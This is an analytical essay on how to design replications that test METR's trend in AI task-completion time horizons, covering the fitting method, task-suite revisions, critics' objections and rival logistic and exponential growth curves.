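# Designing replications that settle disagreements about extrapolating AI capability trends

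## Capability trends, and what it means to replicate one

A capability trend is a regular change over time in some measure of what AI systems can do. The best known comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. METR has found that the length of the software tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person, doubles every few months. Forecasters extrapolate from such a trend by extending it beyond the dates, tasks or settings in which it was measured. If the doubling continues for two more years and holds for ordinary programming jobs as well as for METR's test tasks, AI systems will complete projects that take a skilled person weeks or months.

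Much depends on whether those two conditions hold. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that the *New York Times* compared METR's chart to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and that the chart helped set off campaigns to slow AI development. Critics have responded with many essays and reanalyses. Much of this debate relies on data METR has already published, which both sides can usually reconcile with their views. New data would help more, but only where the two sides expect different results. Identifying where their expectations differ, before anyone collects the data, requires some knowledge of how METR estimates a doubling time from passed and failed tasks.

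### From passed tasks to a doubling time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. It used a task suite, a fixed set of 170 tasks for testing every model. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes about eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks. They used the geometric mean (an average suited to quantities that differ by multiples) of the successful times as the task's length, or human baseline. They estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no usable timings. Critics dispute this and other features of the baselines. Thirteen models, released between 2019 and 2025, then tried each task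 about eight times, and the researchers converted every attempt into a pass or a fail.

Models pass short tasks more often than long ones. To turn that pattern into a single number for each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task and *t* is the time a person needs for it. The other two quantities, *h* and *β*, come out of the fit and differ from model to model. When *t* equals *h* the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR calls this the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* fixes how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, rearranges the curve to give the horizon at any chosen success rate *p*:

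$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For a hypothetical model with *h* = 60 minutes and *β* = 1, the curve simplifies to *p* = 60/(60 + *t*), with *t* in minutes. The model has an 80% chance of succeeding at a 15-minute task, 50% at a one-hour task, 20% at a four-hour task and 11% at an eight-hour task. These values are close to a real case. Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

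Models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's standing page of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a one-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for an hour. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a one-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every one-hour task. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes under its original suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

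The trend appears only when METR sets the horizons against the calendar. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

$$\log_2 h = a + b\,d$$

where *d* is the model's release date in months. Each rise of 1 in log₂ *h* is a doubling, so the doubling time is 1/*b*. Suppose that, fourteen months after the one-hour model above, some company releases a model with a four-hour horizon. With *h* in minutes, log₂ *h* has gone from 5.9 to 7.9, which is two doublings in fourteen months, or one every seven. The real fit does the same with all the leading models at once. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the logistic curves make no use of release dates. The steady growth is therefore an observation about successive models, and nothing in the curve-fitting forces it to appear.

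Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of this line than in any single model's horizon. Two tasks that take humans the same time can differ widely in difficulty for an AI. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long by roughly the same factor, which moves the whole line up but hardly changes its slope. A replication showing that METR's horizons are all twice as long as they should be would correct the horizons but leave the doubling time unchanged.

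### The findings, and the suite behind each

METR published its first result in March 2025. Over the six years from 2019, the horizon had doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The horizon would, by simple extrapolation, reach one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Kwa and colleagues also found that the horizon doubled about every three months among 2024 models alone, but they thought that trend covered too few models and too short a period to extrapolate soundly.

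That hint of acceleration became harder to dismiss in January 2026, when METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1. The new version added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. It had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. Estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, so that the suite now measured a slightly different trend.

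The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days under both versions. This is less reassuring than it looks, because METR had not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Both lines therefore used the old estimates for these three models, and points at the far end of a line affect its slope most. Depending on the start year, the same release supports growth of about 3.6 times a year (since 2019), 7 times (since 2023) or 17 times (since 2024). An outside commentary, *METR Time Horizons*, gives a growth rate of ten times a year.

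In its February progress report, METR (2026) called version 1.1 of the suite nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do almost all of its tasks. A suite cannot show where a model's limit lies if the model fails few of its tasks. In May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The update of 20 November 2026 is therefore based on new, harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities most relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, says the additions include tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original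 suite, and some more open-ended ones. It also reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

The estimated doubling time fell from 212 days in March 2025 to 89 in January 2026. Most of that drop comes from starting the trend line later, since the first paper had already found a doubling about every three months for the models of 2024 alone. Some of it may reflect continued acceleration. The suite, the set of models and the starting date have all changed between estimates, and each can shift the slope.

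The choice of slope matters a good deal for forecasts. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. A horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, is about 3.8 doublings longer. A model would reach it in early 2027 if each doubling takes 89 days, or in the spring of 2028 if each takes seven months. Even the 2028 date is earlier than the earliest date in the March 2025 range, provided that an hour on the 1.1 suite is equivalent to an hour on the original one.

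### Ways of checking the trend

The easiest check is a reanalysis, a new analysis of an earlier study's data. METR publishes its data and code, so anyone can attempt one. In METR's logistic curve, every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the curve's shape from the data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty barely changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore advanced much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both gains are tenfold on METR's scale. They do not challenge the exponential growth itself.

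In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested another assumption, that METR knows exactly how long each task takes a human. Allowing for uncertainty in these times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were more sensitive. A systematic error in the times as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR has also corrected its own estimates. In March 2026 it described a curve-fitting mistake, and fixing it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

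Reanalysis can show whether a result depends on a choice the analyst made. On the evidence so far, the doubling time mostly does not, except for the choice of starting date. Reanalysis cannot show whether METR happened to pick tasks that suit AI systems, because it uses the same tasks.

A direct replication gathers new data by the same method as the earlier study, which here would mean writing new tasks to the same specification, timing new people on them and running the same models again. METR considers the choice of tasks its largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. New tasks also guard against contamination, the presence of a test's tasks or solutions in a model's training data, which can let a model pass from memory. METR keeps about 85% of its suite private for this reason. A few tasks can change an estimate substantially, whether or not contamination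 is the cause. When METR left out the public tasks, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 12 hours to a little over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR attributed the gap to the model's real strength at a handful of optimisation tasks.

Time Horizon 1.1 is partly a direct replication, but it kept 155 of the original 170 tasks, so the two versions could hardly disagree by much. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, in part because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Most sciences do not have this problem, since a psychologist repeating an old experiment, for example, can recruit new students. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the original GPT-3 any more, so a full direct replication of the early years of the trend is no longer possible.

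METR ran a narrower repetition, with the same tasks and models but different software for running the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Most of the changes could be due to chance, but across the tasks GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o3, did significantly better with the old software. The likely cause is elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts and computing budget that testers give a model to get its best performance. A replicator who measures a shorter horizon than METR did may have elicited less of the model's ability.

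A conceptual replication tests the same claim with different tasks, people or measures. Kwa and colleagues ran one in their original paper, using SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of problems from large open-source software projects. The horizon again grew exponentially, but it doubled in around 70 days, compared with 104 days on their own tasks for models of 2024. They traced the difference to human time estimates that were too low for the easiest problems. *WeirdML Time Horizons* departed further from METR's method by using an unrelated benchmark and having a language model estimate the human times. It found a doubling time of roughly five months for models from June 2023 to February 2026. The essay finds this fairly consistent with METR's seven months, but METR's own figures for models since 2023 are a fairer comparison. Those are 131 or 165 days, depending on the task suite, and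 five months lies between them.

This agreement is good evidence that the trend is more than a quirk of METR's tasks. Disagreement would have been much harder to interpret, because if the WeirdML data had given a doubling time of fifteen months, a defender of the trend could have blamed the machine-made time estimates.

None of these checks tests predictions about future models, which are what most of the disagreement is about. The only way to test an extrapolation in time is to wait for new models and measure them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discusses one such forecast. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks METR estimated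 Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. But the confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, extending well beyond both ends of the forecast's range. In May METR declared measurements above 16 hours unreliable, which would include the forecast's median, and in November it added much longer tasks. Whether the forecast was good depends on which task suite is used to judge it, and nobody had settled that in January.

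### When a study counts as a replication

Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, define a replication as a study for which "any outcome would be considered diagnostic evidence about a claim ...". A result that agrees with the claim must raise confidence in it, and a result that disagrees must lower it, though not necessarily by the same amount. They reject the common idea that replicating a study means repeating its procedure, since no one can repeat an earthquake or an election, and even in a laboratory something always differs.

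The definition excludes reanalysis because the data are old; Nosek and Errington classify that as a test of robustness. It includes measuring new models, just as a new earthquake with the right features can test a theory suggested by an earlier one. Many conceptual replications meet only half of the definition, because researchers count a success as support but attribute a failure to the changed conditions. Nosek and Errington call such a study a generalizability test. To tell the difference, they propose that researchers ask themselves whether a contrary result would make them less confident in the claim. For this reason, they think the division into direct and conceptual replication is unhelpful. The labels don't settle whether a result should change anyone's mind, though they are still useful for describing what changed between two studies.

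Whether a result contradicts a trend depends on the exact claim. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of economically valuable work, and reports similar exponential growth in the other domains it has examined. A five-minute horizon in bookkeeping, for example, would therefore not contradict METR. If that horizon stayed at five minutes through two years of new models, it would count against the wider claim of similar growth across domains, but the claim about software tasks could still hold.

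Because the definition rests on what people expect, two camps can disagree about whether a study is a replication at all, and they may decide only once they know the result. Changing one's mind at that point is sometimes right. Nosek and Errington give the example of Otto Loewi, who showed with frog hearts that nerves signal by releasing a chemical. Later attempts, some of them Loewi's own, failed. It eventually turned out that Loewi had used winter frogs and the failed attempts had used summer frogs, whose hearts respond differently, so those attempts had not tested the same thing. But anyone who dislikes a result can look for a similar difference to explain it away, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the difference really matters.

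Other sciences have had this problem on a large scale. Nosek and Errington count six large projects that tried to replicate 190 claims from the social and behavioural sciences and succeeded with 90. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* lists publication bias and a high rate of "questionable research practices" among the features of the replication crisis. These practices are habits of analysis that produce false positives, and choosing a starting year after seeing the data would be one. An analyst free to do that could report a doubling time of either 89 or 196 days from METR's January release alone.

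Researchers have developed several remedies. Preregistration is a dated public record of the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis, made before the results are known. For a capability trend, it would fix the starting year and the task suite. In a registered report, a journal reviews that plan and accepts the article before the data exist, so publication does not depend on whether the result is exciting or welcome. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together after agreeing on what each side predicts. Both sides must also say, before the outcome is known, whether they will treat the study as a replication.

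## The separate claims inside one disagreement

Two sides have to know which claim they disagree about before they can say what each predicts. Someone who calls METR's trend wrong may mean that METR mismeasured the past, that an exponential curve describes the past poorly, that the curve will bend, that the trend does not carry over to other work, or that it does not have the consequences people infer from it. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other four, and a study that tests one often has no bearing on the rest.

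### Five ways for the trend to be wrong

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), the best-known attack on the measurements, argues that unrepresentative baselines and contaminated tasks make the data too noisy to support any conclusion. *How to game the METR plot* adds that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. Defenders usually reply that if every task time is wrong by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change. Witkin answers that the factor varies with task length, because experts might finish long tasks in far less time than METR's baseliners did, but nobody can do a very short task much faster.

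It is easy to work out how much this would matter. Suppose that an expert's time *t′* is related to the baseliner's time *t* by a power law:

$$t' = c\,t^{\gamma} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{new doubling time} = \frac{\text{old doubling time}}{\gamma}$$

The defenders point out that the constant *c* drops out, while Witkin argues that *γ* is below 1. Witkin gives the example of a task that takes a baseliner five hours and an expert one hour. If experts have no advantage on one-minute tasks and their advantage grows steadily from there, *γ* is 0.72, and a doubling time of seven months becomes nearly ten. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Thomas Kwa expects errors of this kind to matter little, because the tasks' lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. A fivefold distortion spread over that whole range would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to eight and a half months. But Kwa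 also reports a colleague's worry that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, accept METR's measurements but dispute the curve METR fits to them. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons, and its steepest point, after which growth slows, fell in June 2025. They minimise the error in the horizon itself, so the latest models, which have by far the longest horizons, almost entirely determine the curve. METR minimises the error in the horizon's logarithm, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues concede that this difference makes the two fits hard to compare, and they offer theirs as a plausible alternative rather than a refutation.

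Past data may not be enough to tell which curve a trend follows. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four curves to METR's data: an exponential, two that grow faster and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. A commenter from METR guessed that if models going back to 2019 were included, the exponential or something slightly faster would fit best. Moss added those models, and the four curves still fitted about equally well.

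Curves that match on past data can diverge afterwards, so whether the trend will bend is a separate question. *METR Time Horizons* accepts the recent fast growth but expects a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes up a sizeable share of computing spending. Ge and colleagues expect a plateau unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Kwa sees a good argument for an upward bend, because an AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential never reaches. METR's November 2026 update found rapid improvement on harder tasks, so there is no sign of a plateau yet.

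Other critics accept the trend for METR's tasks but doubt that it holds elsewhere. Adam Scholl (2025), in *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, points out that every task in the suite is precisely specified and automatically checkable. Companies can train models on whatever they can check automatically, so Scholl expects such tasks to make AI look more capable than it is. METR answers with its follow-up study of other domains, which found similar horizons in mathematics and horizons 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use, with exponential growth in both. Kwa admits to one unexplained exception, which comes from SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should reflect the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success.

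On the remaining question of consequences, *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* argues that METR's study does not imply that we will soon have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Kwa agrees with much of the caution. Some jobs are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and the suite contains no tasks that require working with other people, as most months-long projects do. A defender in the comments on *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* (2025) replies that AI research consists of many tasks shorter than a month, so an AI that could do those would speed up the rest.

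| Claim | Held by | Defenders' answer | Study that could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR mismeasured the past | Witkin | A constant error in task times leaves the doubling time alone | Time new people, including experts, on the same tasks |
| An exponential misdescribes the past | Ge and colleagues | A straight line fits the logarithms of the horizons closely | Reanalyse the data, with the curves and the measure of error fixed beforehand |
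| The curve will bend | *METR Time Horizons* | It has not levelled off so far, and may steepen | Measure new models and compare them with dated forecasts |
| It does not carry over to other work | Scholl | Horizons grow exponentially in other domains too | Run successive models on work that people have to judge by hand |
| It does not imply the consequences | *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* | Automating shorter tasks is enough to speed up AI research | Run randomised trials of AI assistance at work, or check dated forecasts of economic effects |

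People in these debates sometimes notice that they have been arguing about different claims. One commenter on Scholl's essay asked whether the objection was to the trend itself or only to predictions about what AI can do at a given date. Another commenter, speaking for themselves, replied that METR's work gave modest support to the trend in software and almost no evidence about when AI could invent new science.

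### The exchange under Witkin's essay

Witkin's essay in Transformer concludes that the graph "cannot be saved". A reader objected in the comments that the useful question was how far the graph should change one's views, and that the answer was clearly not zero. The reader thought critics would help most by writing down exactly how far they expected the trend to generalise. As an example, the reader cited some commentators' claim in 2025 that the trend would not extend beyond software engineering, which the reader said METR had since investigated and found to be probably wrong.

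The reader thought the essay could supply another such prediction, since it implies that METR's baseliners took longer than people recruited and paid differently would have. Witkin could write up a few of these predictions and take them to METR, or to "your favourite non-METR research group that wants to do a replication".

Witkin replied that the proper update was zero, because the graph had some signal but so much noise that updating on it would be no better than flipping a coin. Witkin thought the only safe conclusion was that AI is improving at software engineering, which nobody doubted. Witkin said METR's results in other domains did not help because they had the same faults: annotators had guessed many of the task times, the tasks were unrealistic, and AI companies were training their models for them. Witkin was busy and might write down some predictions, but made "no promises".

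This left nothing to test, because "the proper update is zero" is advice about what to infer from the graph, not a prediction. A new study could find a doubling time of four months or fourteen without contradicting it. If new results agreed with METR's, Witkin could attribute the agreement to shared errors, as with the other domains. The reader's "not zero" is also compatible with almost any result. A second reader came closer to a prediction. This reader imagined a thousand programmers at one company timing themselves on a difficult task from their own codebase, and expected AI models to show the same pattern of growth against those better baselines, but gave no numbers either.

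Both sides could have made forecasts that a replication would test. Witkin writes that a larger, random sample of engineers could make the growth curve "much shallower". Witkin could have predicted that if engineers with the relevant expertise redid METR's tasks for a fixed fee, the doubling time for the models in the March 2025 paper would be above ten months. The first reader could have predicted that it would stay below eight and a half. A result between those two figures would have settled little, but a result outside that range would have counted against one of them. If Witkin expected nothing beyond noise, a very wide forecast, such as three to thirty months, could have expressed that and been scored against a narrower one.

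*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* argued in 2025 that METR's plot did not justify forecasts of AGI before 2030. A commenter similarly asked what evidence would change the author's mind, and the author listed several things, including AI models playing Pokémon better, language models making a few novel discoveries, and METR's results holding up. In 2026 the author added "It looks like I was wrong!" to the top of the post. The list had no thresholds or dates, so an outsider can't tell which item persuaded the author, but it was still a better basis for changing one's mind than Witkin and the reader had.

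### Lewis's argument about scales

All of this assumes that "exponential" describes something about AI. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that it may describe only the scale. Claims that ability is growing exponentially, or slowing down, require an interval scale, on which each unit stands for the same difference in ability, as each degree Celsius stands for the same difference in temperature. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. Lewis thinks every existing measure of AI ability has this problem, so these measures can rank models but can't show how far apart they are.

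Lewis compares two popular charts. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rises in a fairly straight line. METR's time horizon shoots upwards. Lewis thinks that these are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. The share of METR's tasks that a model completes also rises in roughly straight lines, with a steeper slope since 2024, and every six percentage points go with about one doubling of the horizon:

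$$h \approx h_0 \cdot 2^{s/6}$$

Here *s* is the model's score in percentage points and *h*₀ is a constant. A model that improves from 50% to 62% has quadrupled its horizon, *h*. The same progress therefore looks steady on a plot of *s* and sharply accelerating on a plot of *h*.

Lewis suggests that the trend is exponential because of how human completion times grow with difficulty. Research on test-taking finds that the time a person needs grows exponentially as tasks get harder relative to that person's ability. If an AI's ability rose by equal steps, the human time for the tasks it could complete would then rise by equal multiples. A result from Nguyen and Fithian fits this account. They estimated each AI's ability directly from its passes and failures, without converting it into hours, and the rescaled abilities were almost identical to METR's estimates on a logarithmic axis.

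Taking hours literally as units of ability also has odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than 293, so one version update would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. Lewis admits that this example may be unfair, since the estimates are very uncertain at that length and the jump is much smaller for the 80% horizon. But any exponential trend leads to the same result. If the horizon doubles every six months, the last seven months always contain more than half of all progress to date.

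One could reply that hours are not an arbitrary scale. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* criticizes other benchmarks on similar grounds but exempts METR's horizon as a "natural" measure. Lewis agrees that an hour is a real unit with a real zero, and objects only to treating it as a unit of ability. Running speed is also a real quantity, but a footballer who runs twice as fast is not twice as good. One commenter on *General capability* wrote that almost everyone who works on these metrics agrees with Lewis. That seems right, and it limits how far the objection applies to METR, whose forecasts are in hours.

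Which scale shows "true" ability is a conceptual question. Any rescaling of the axis that keeps the models in order leaves every observed pass and fail unchanged, so no replication could favour one scale over another. People can still check a forecast that some model will reach a horizon of 167 hours by the end of 2028, because they don't need to decide how much ability an hour represents. Lewis's own advice is to "deflate to specifics, and argue in their native currency".

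Lewis's explanation for the apparent acceleration in 2024 can also be tested. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks, most of which take a few seconds, with a set of tasks that take minutes or hours. Scores start to climb faster at about the point where models move from the first set to the second. Lewis suspects that the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, so steady progress looks faster once models reach them. A replicator could build a suite in which tasks of every length separate models equally sharply, then rerun the models that are still available. If Lewis is right, most of the acceleration should disappear.

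The other testable part is about baselines. Lewis predicts that more skilled baseliners would shorten all the times by roughly the same multiple, which would make *γ* about 1 and leave the doubling time unchanged. Witkin expects the times for long tasks to shrink by a larger multiple. These two critics of the graph therefore expect different results from the same timing study, and Lewis agrees with METR on this point.

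### Finding the claim on which two people differ

Two people can find out where they differ by forecasting the same future measurements. They list feasible studies, with at least one for each of the five claims. Then, without seeing each other's answers, they each write down a best guess for every study's result and a range they think has an 80% chance of containing it. The table uses invented numbers to show how this might turn out for a critic who began by attacking METR's baselines.

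| Future measurement | Critic expects | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time for the models of 2019 to 2025, with experts' task times | 8 months (7 to 10) | 7 months (6 to 8) |
| Horizon of the best model at the end of 2027 | 150 hours (50 to 500) | 300 hours (100 to 900) |
| Doubling time on programming jobs that clients judge by hand | 20 months (14 to 30) | 6 months (4 to 9) |

They then look for the forecasts that differ most relative to the width of their ranges. The two horizons for 2027 differ by a factor of two, but most of the likely results would fit both forecasts. Moss's curves show the same problem in a real case. On average, the exponential reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 and one of the faster curves reaches it in November 2027, yet their 95% ranges overlap from March to October 2028. In the invented table, only the ranges for hand-judged jobs are fully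 separate. The critic's real objection is that the trend does not carry over to other work, so these two would waste money by paying experts to redo METR's tasks.

If the ranges overlap everywhere, the pair probably disagree about definitions, such as what counts as "capability", or about evidence that none of the listed studies would produce. If they find a gap, each should say whether they would change their mind if the other's forecast came true. A critic who would still call the trend meaningless after seeing a six-month doubling time on hand-judged jobs has some other objection, and the two need to add to the list.

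## Where rival growth curves make different predictions

Anyone who proposes a growth curve is committed to a time horizon for every future month, so the claim that the trend will bend is easier to test than the other four. In the simplest curve, the exponential, the horizon *h* starts at *h*₀ and doubles every *τ* months. With *d* for the date in months:

$$h(d) = h_0 \cdot 2^{d/\tau}$$

A logistic curve starts in the same way but levels off at a ceiling *K*:

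$$h(d) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-k(d - d_0)}}$$

The constant *k* sets the speed, and *d*₀ is the inflection point, the date of fastest growth, when the horizon is exactly half of *K*. In faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If each is shorter by a fraction *r*, and the first takes *τ* months, then

$$h(d) = h_0\left(1 - \frac{d}{d^*}\right)^{-\alpha}, \qquad d^* = \frac{\tau}{r}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1 - r)}$$

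and the horizon becomes infinite at the date *d*\*.

The table compares three hypothetical models that all start with a horizon near one hour and a doubling time of six months. The logistic has a ceiling of 32 hours. In the last column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite after 60 months.

| Months | Logistic | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
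|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 hours | 1.0 hours | 1.0 hours |
| 12 | 3.6 hours | 4.0 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 24 | 11 hours | 16 hours | 29 hours |
| 36 | 21 hours | 64 hours | 415 hours |

After a year, the highest figure is about 20% above the lowest, well within METR's usual factor-of-two uncertainty, so nobody could tell the three apart. Two years later, the highest is about twenty times the lowest.

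A little algebra shows why a coming plateau is so hard to see. Compare the logistic with the exponential that it follows at the start:

$$\frac{h_{\text{logistic}}}{h_{\text{exponential}}} = 1 - \frac{h_{\text{logistic}}}{K}$$

When the horizon is at a tenth of its ceiling, the logistic is only a tenth below the exponential. At the inflection point, it is half as high as the exponential. One doubling time later, the exponential is three times as high as the logistic, and after two doubling times it is five times as high.

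### The two S-curves of Ge, Bastani and Bastani

Ge and colleagues propose two curves that level off. The simpler one is the logistic above, fitted to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Its inflection point falls on 6 June 2025. METR had also considered a logistic in its original paper, but placed the inflection far in the future.

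Their other curve splits ability into two parts that multiply:

$$h = \gamma_1 \, b(d)\,\bigl[1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr]$$

Base ability, *b*, comes from larger models and more data. Reasoning ability, *r*, is zero for models not trained to reason. The two constants *γ* are weights. In the main version, *b* and *r* each follow their own logistic curve. Ge and colleagues estimate that base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning ability would pass its own on 6 June 2026, four months after they published. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

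They support this with a theorem about any number *k* of technologies whose contributions multiply, where each follows its own S-curve and the inflection points are evenly spaced. Before the first inflection point, all *k* grow exponentially, so their product grows like *e* to the power *kx*, where *x* is time. Each technology stops contributing to growth soon after its inflection point, and the product levels off after the last one, which is why they think continued growth depends on new breakthroughs.

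The two-part curve fits the recent past better than the theorem does. In the theorem, every technology is present from the start, so the growth rate can only fall, but METR's estimates show growth speeding up since 2023. The two-part curve can speed up because it adds reasoning partway through, when OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024.

Ge and colleagues compare five fits by their mean squared error. The last column below shows the square root of that error, which is a typical error in minutes.

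| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple logistic | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part, logistic | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part, spline (a flexible curve) | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part, exponential | 2874.67 | 54 minutes |

The simple logistic has by far the smallest error, but it is also the only one of the five curves that Ge and colleagues fitted by minimising this error. METR's curve minimises the error in the logarithm of the horizon, and the two-part curves were fitted to the models' individual passes and failures. The two-part exponential in the bottom row becomes a plain exponential like METR's when *γ*₂ is zero, so a fit that minimised this error could have done at least as well as METR's curve. Instead, its error is more than eight times as large as that of METR's curve. The table therefore reflects what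 each fit minimised at least as much as it reflects the shape of progress.

Early models count for very little in a fit to raw time. GPT-2 has a horizon of about two seconds. A curve that gave it two minutes would be wrong by a factor of 60 but would add only about 4 to the sum of squared errors, while missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% would add 188. Someone who cares about how many minutes of work the newest models can do might reasonably accept that. But whether growth is exponential depends on the ratios between horizons, so it is better to test that by fitting the logarithm of the horizon.

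Ge and colleagues write that their goal is "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile the existing forecasts are. They also call continued exponential growth plausible, though in their conclusion they more boldly describe the increase as "plateauing or possibly linear". They ask researchers to check which curves forecast progress better as data come in. The dates they published make that possible, even if their curves aren't meant as a rigorous forecast.

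### The simple logistic against later models

The ceiling of a logistic is twice its value at the inflection point, so the horizons measured around June 2025 are enough to estimate it. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April, 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. A straight line between o3 and Grok 4 gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, and therefore a ceiling of about 3 hours 25 minutes.

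The fit error limits how far off this estimate can be. A mean squared error of 27.37 across fifteen models gives a total squared error of about 411, so the curve cannot miss any one model by more than about 20 minutes. The curve was therefore no higher than 130 minutes when Grok 4 came out, and lower than that in June. The ceiling cannot be above about 4 hours 20 minutes.

One model, Claude Opus 4.5, had already passed that figure. METR added it to its results page on 19 December 2025, with a horizon of about 4 hours 48 minutes on the original task suite. Ge and colleagues' paper came out seven weeks later but did not include it. This result alone would not have refuted the curve, since METR's 95% interval for the model began below two hours.

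Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Even the low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling, but METR measured this model on the newer 1.1 suite, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same 55% brings it to about 5.3 hours, the low end of the interval, so the logistic was still barely defensible in February. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. To keep the old ceiling, one would have to assume that an hour on the new tasks is equivalent to less than eight minutes on the old ones.

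The published logistic is therefore wrong, and so is the linear alternative. The horizon rose by about 12 minutes a month from o3 to GPT-5, and at that pace it would have reached only three and a half hours in February 2026 and five and a half in November.

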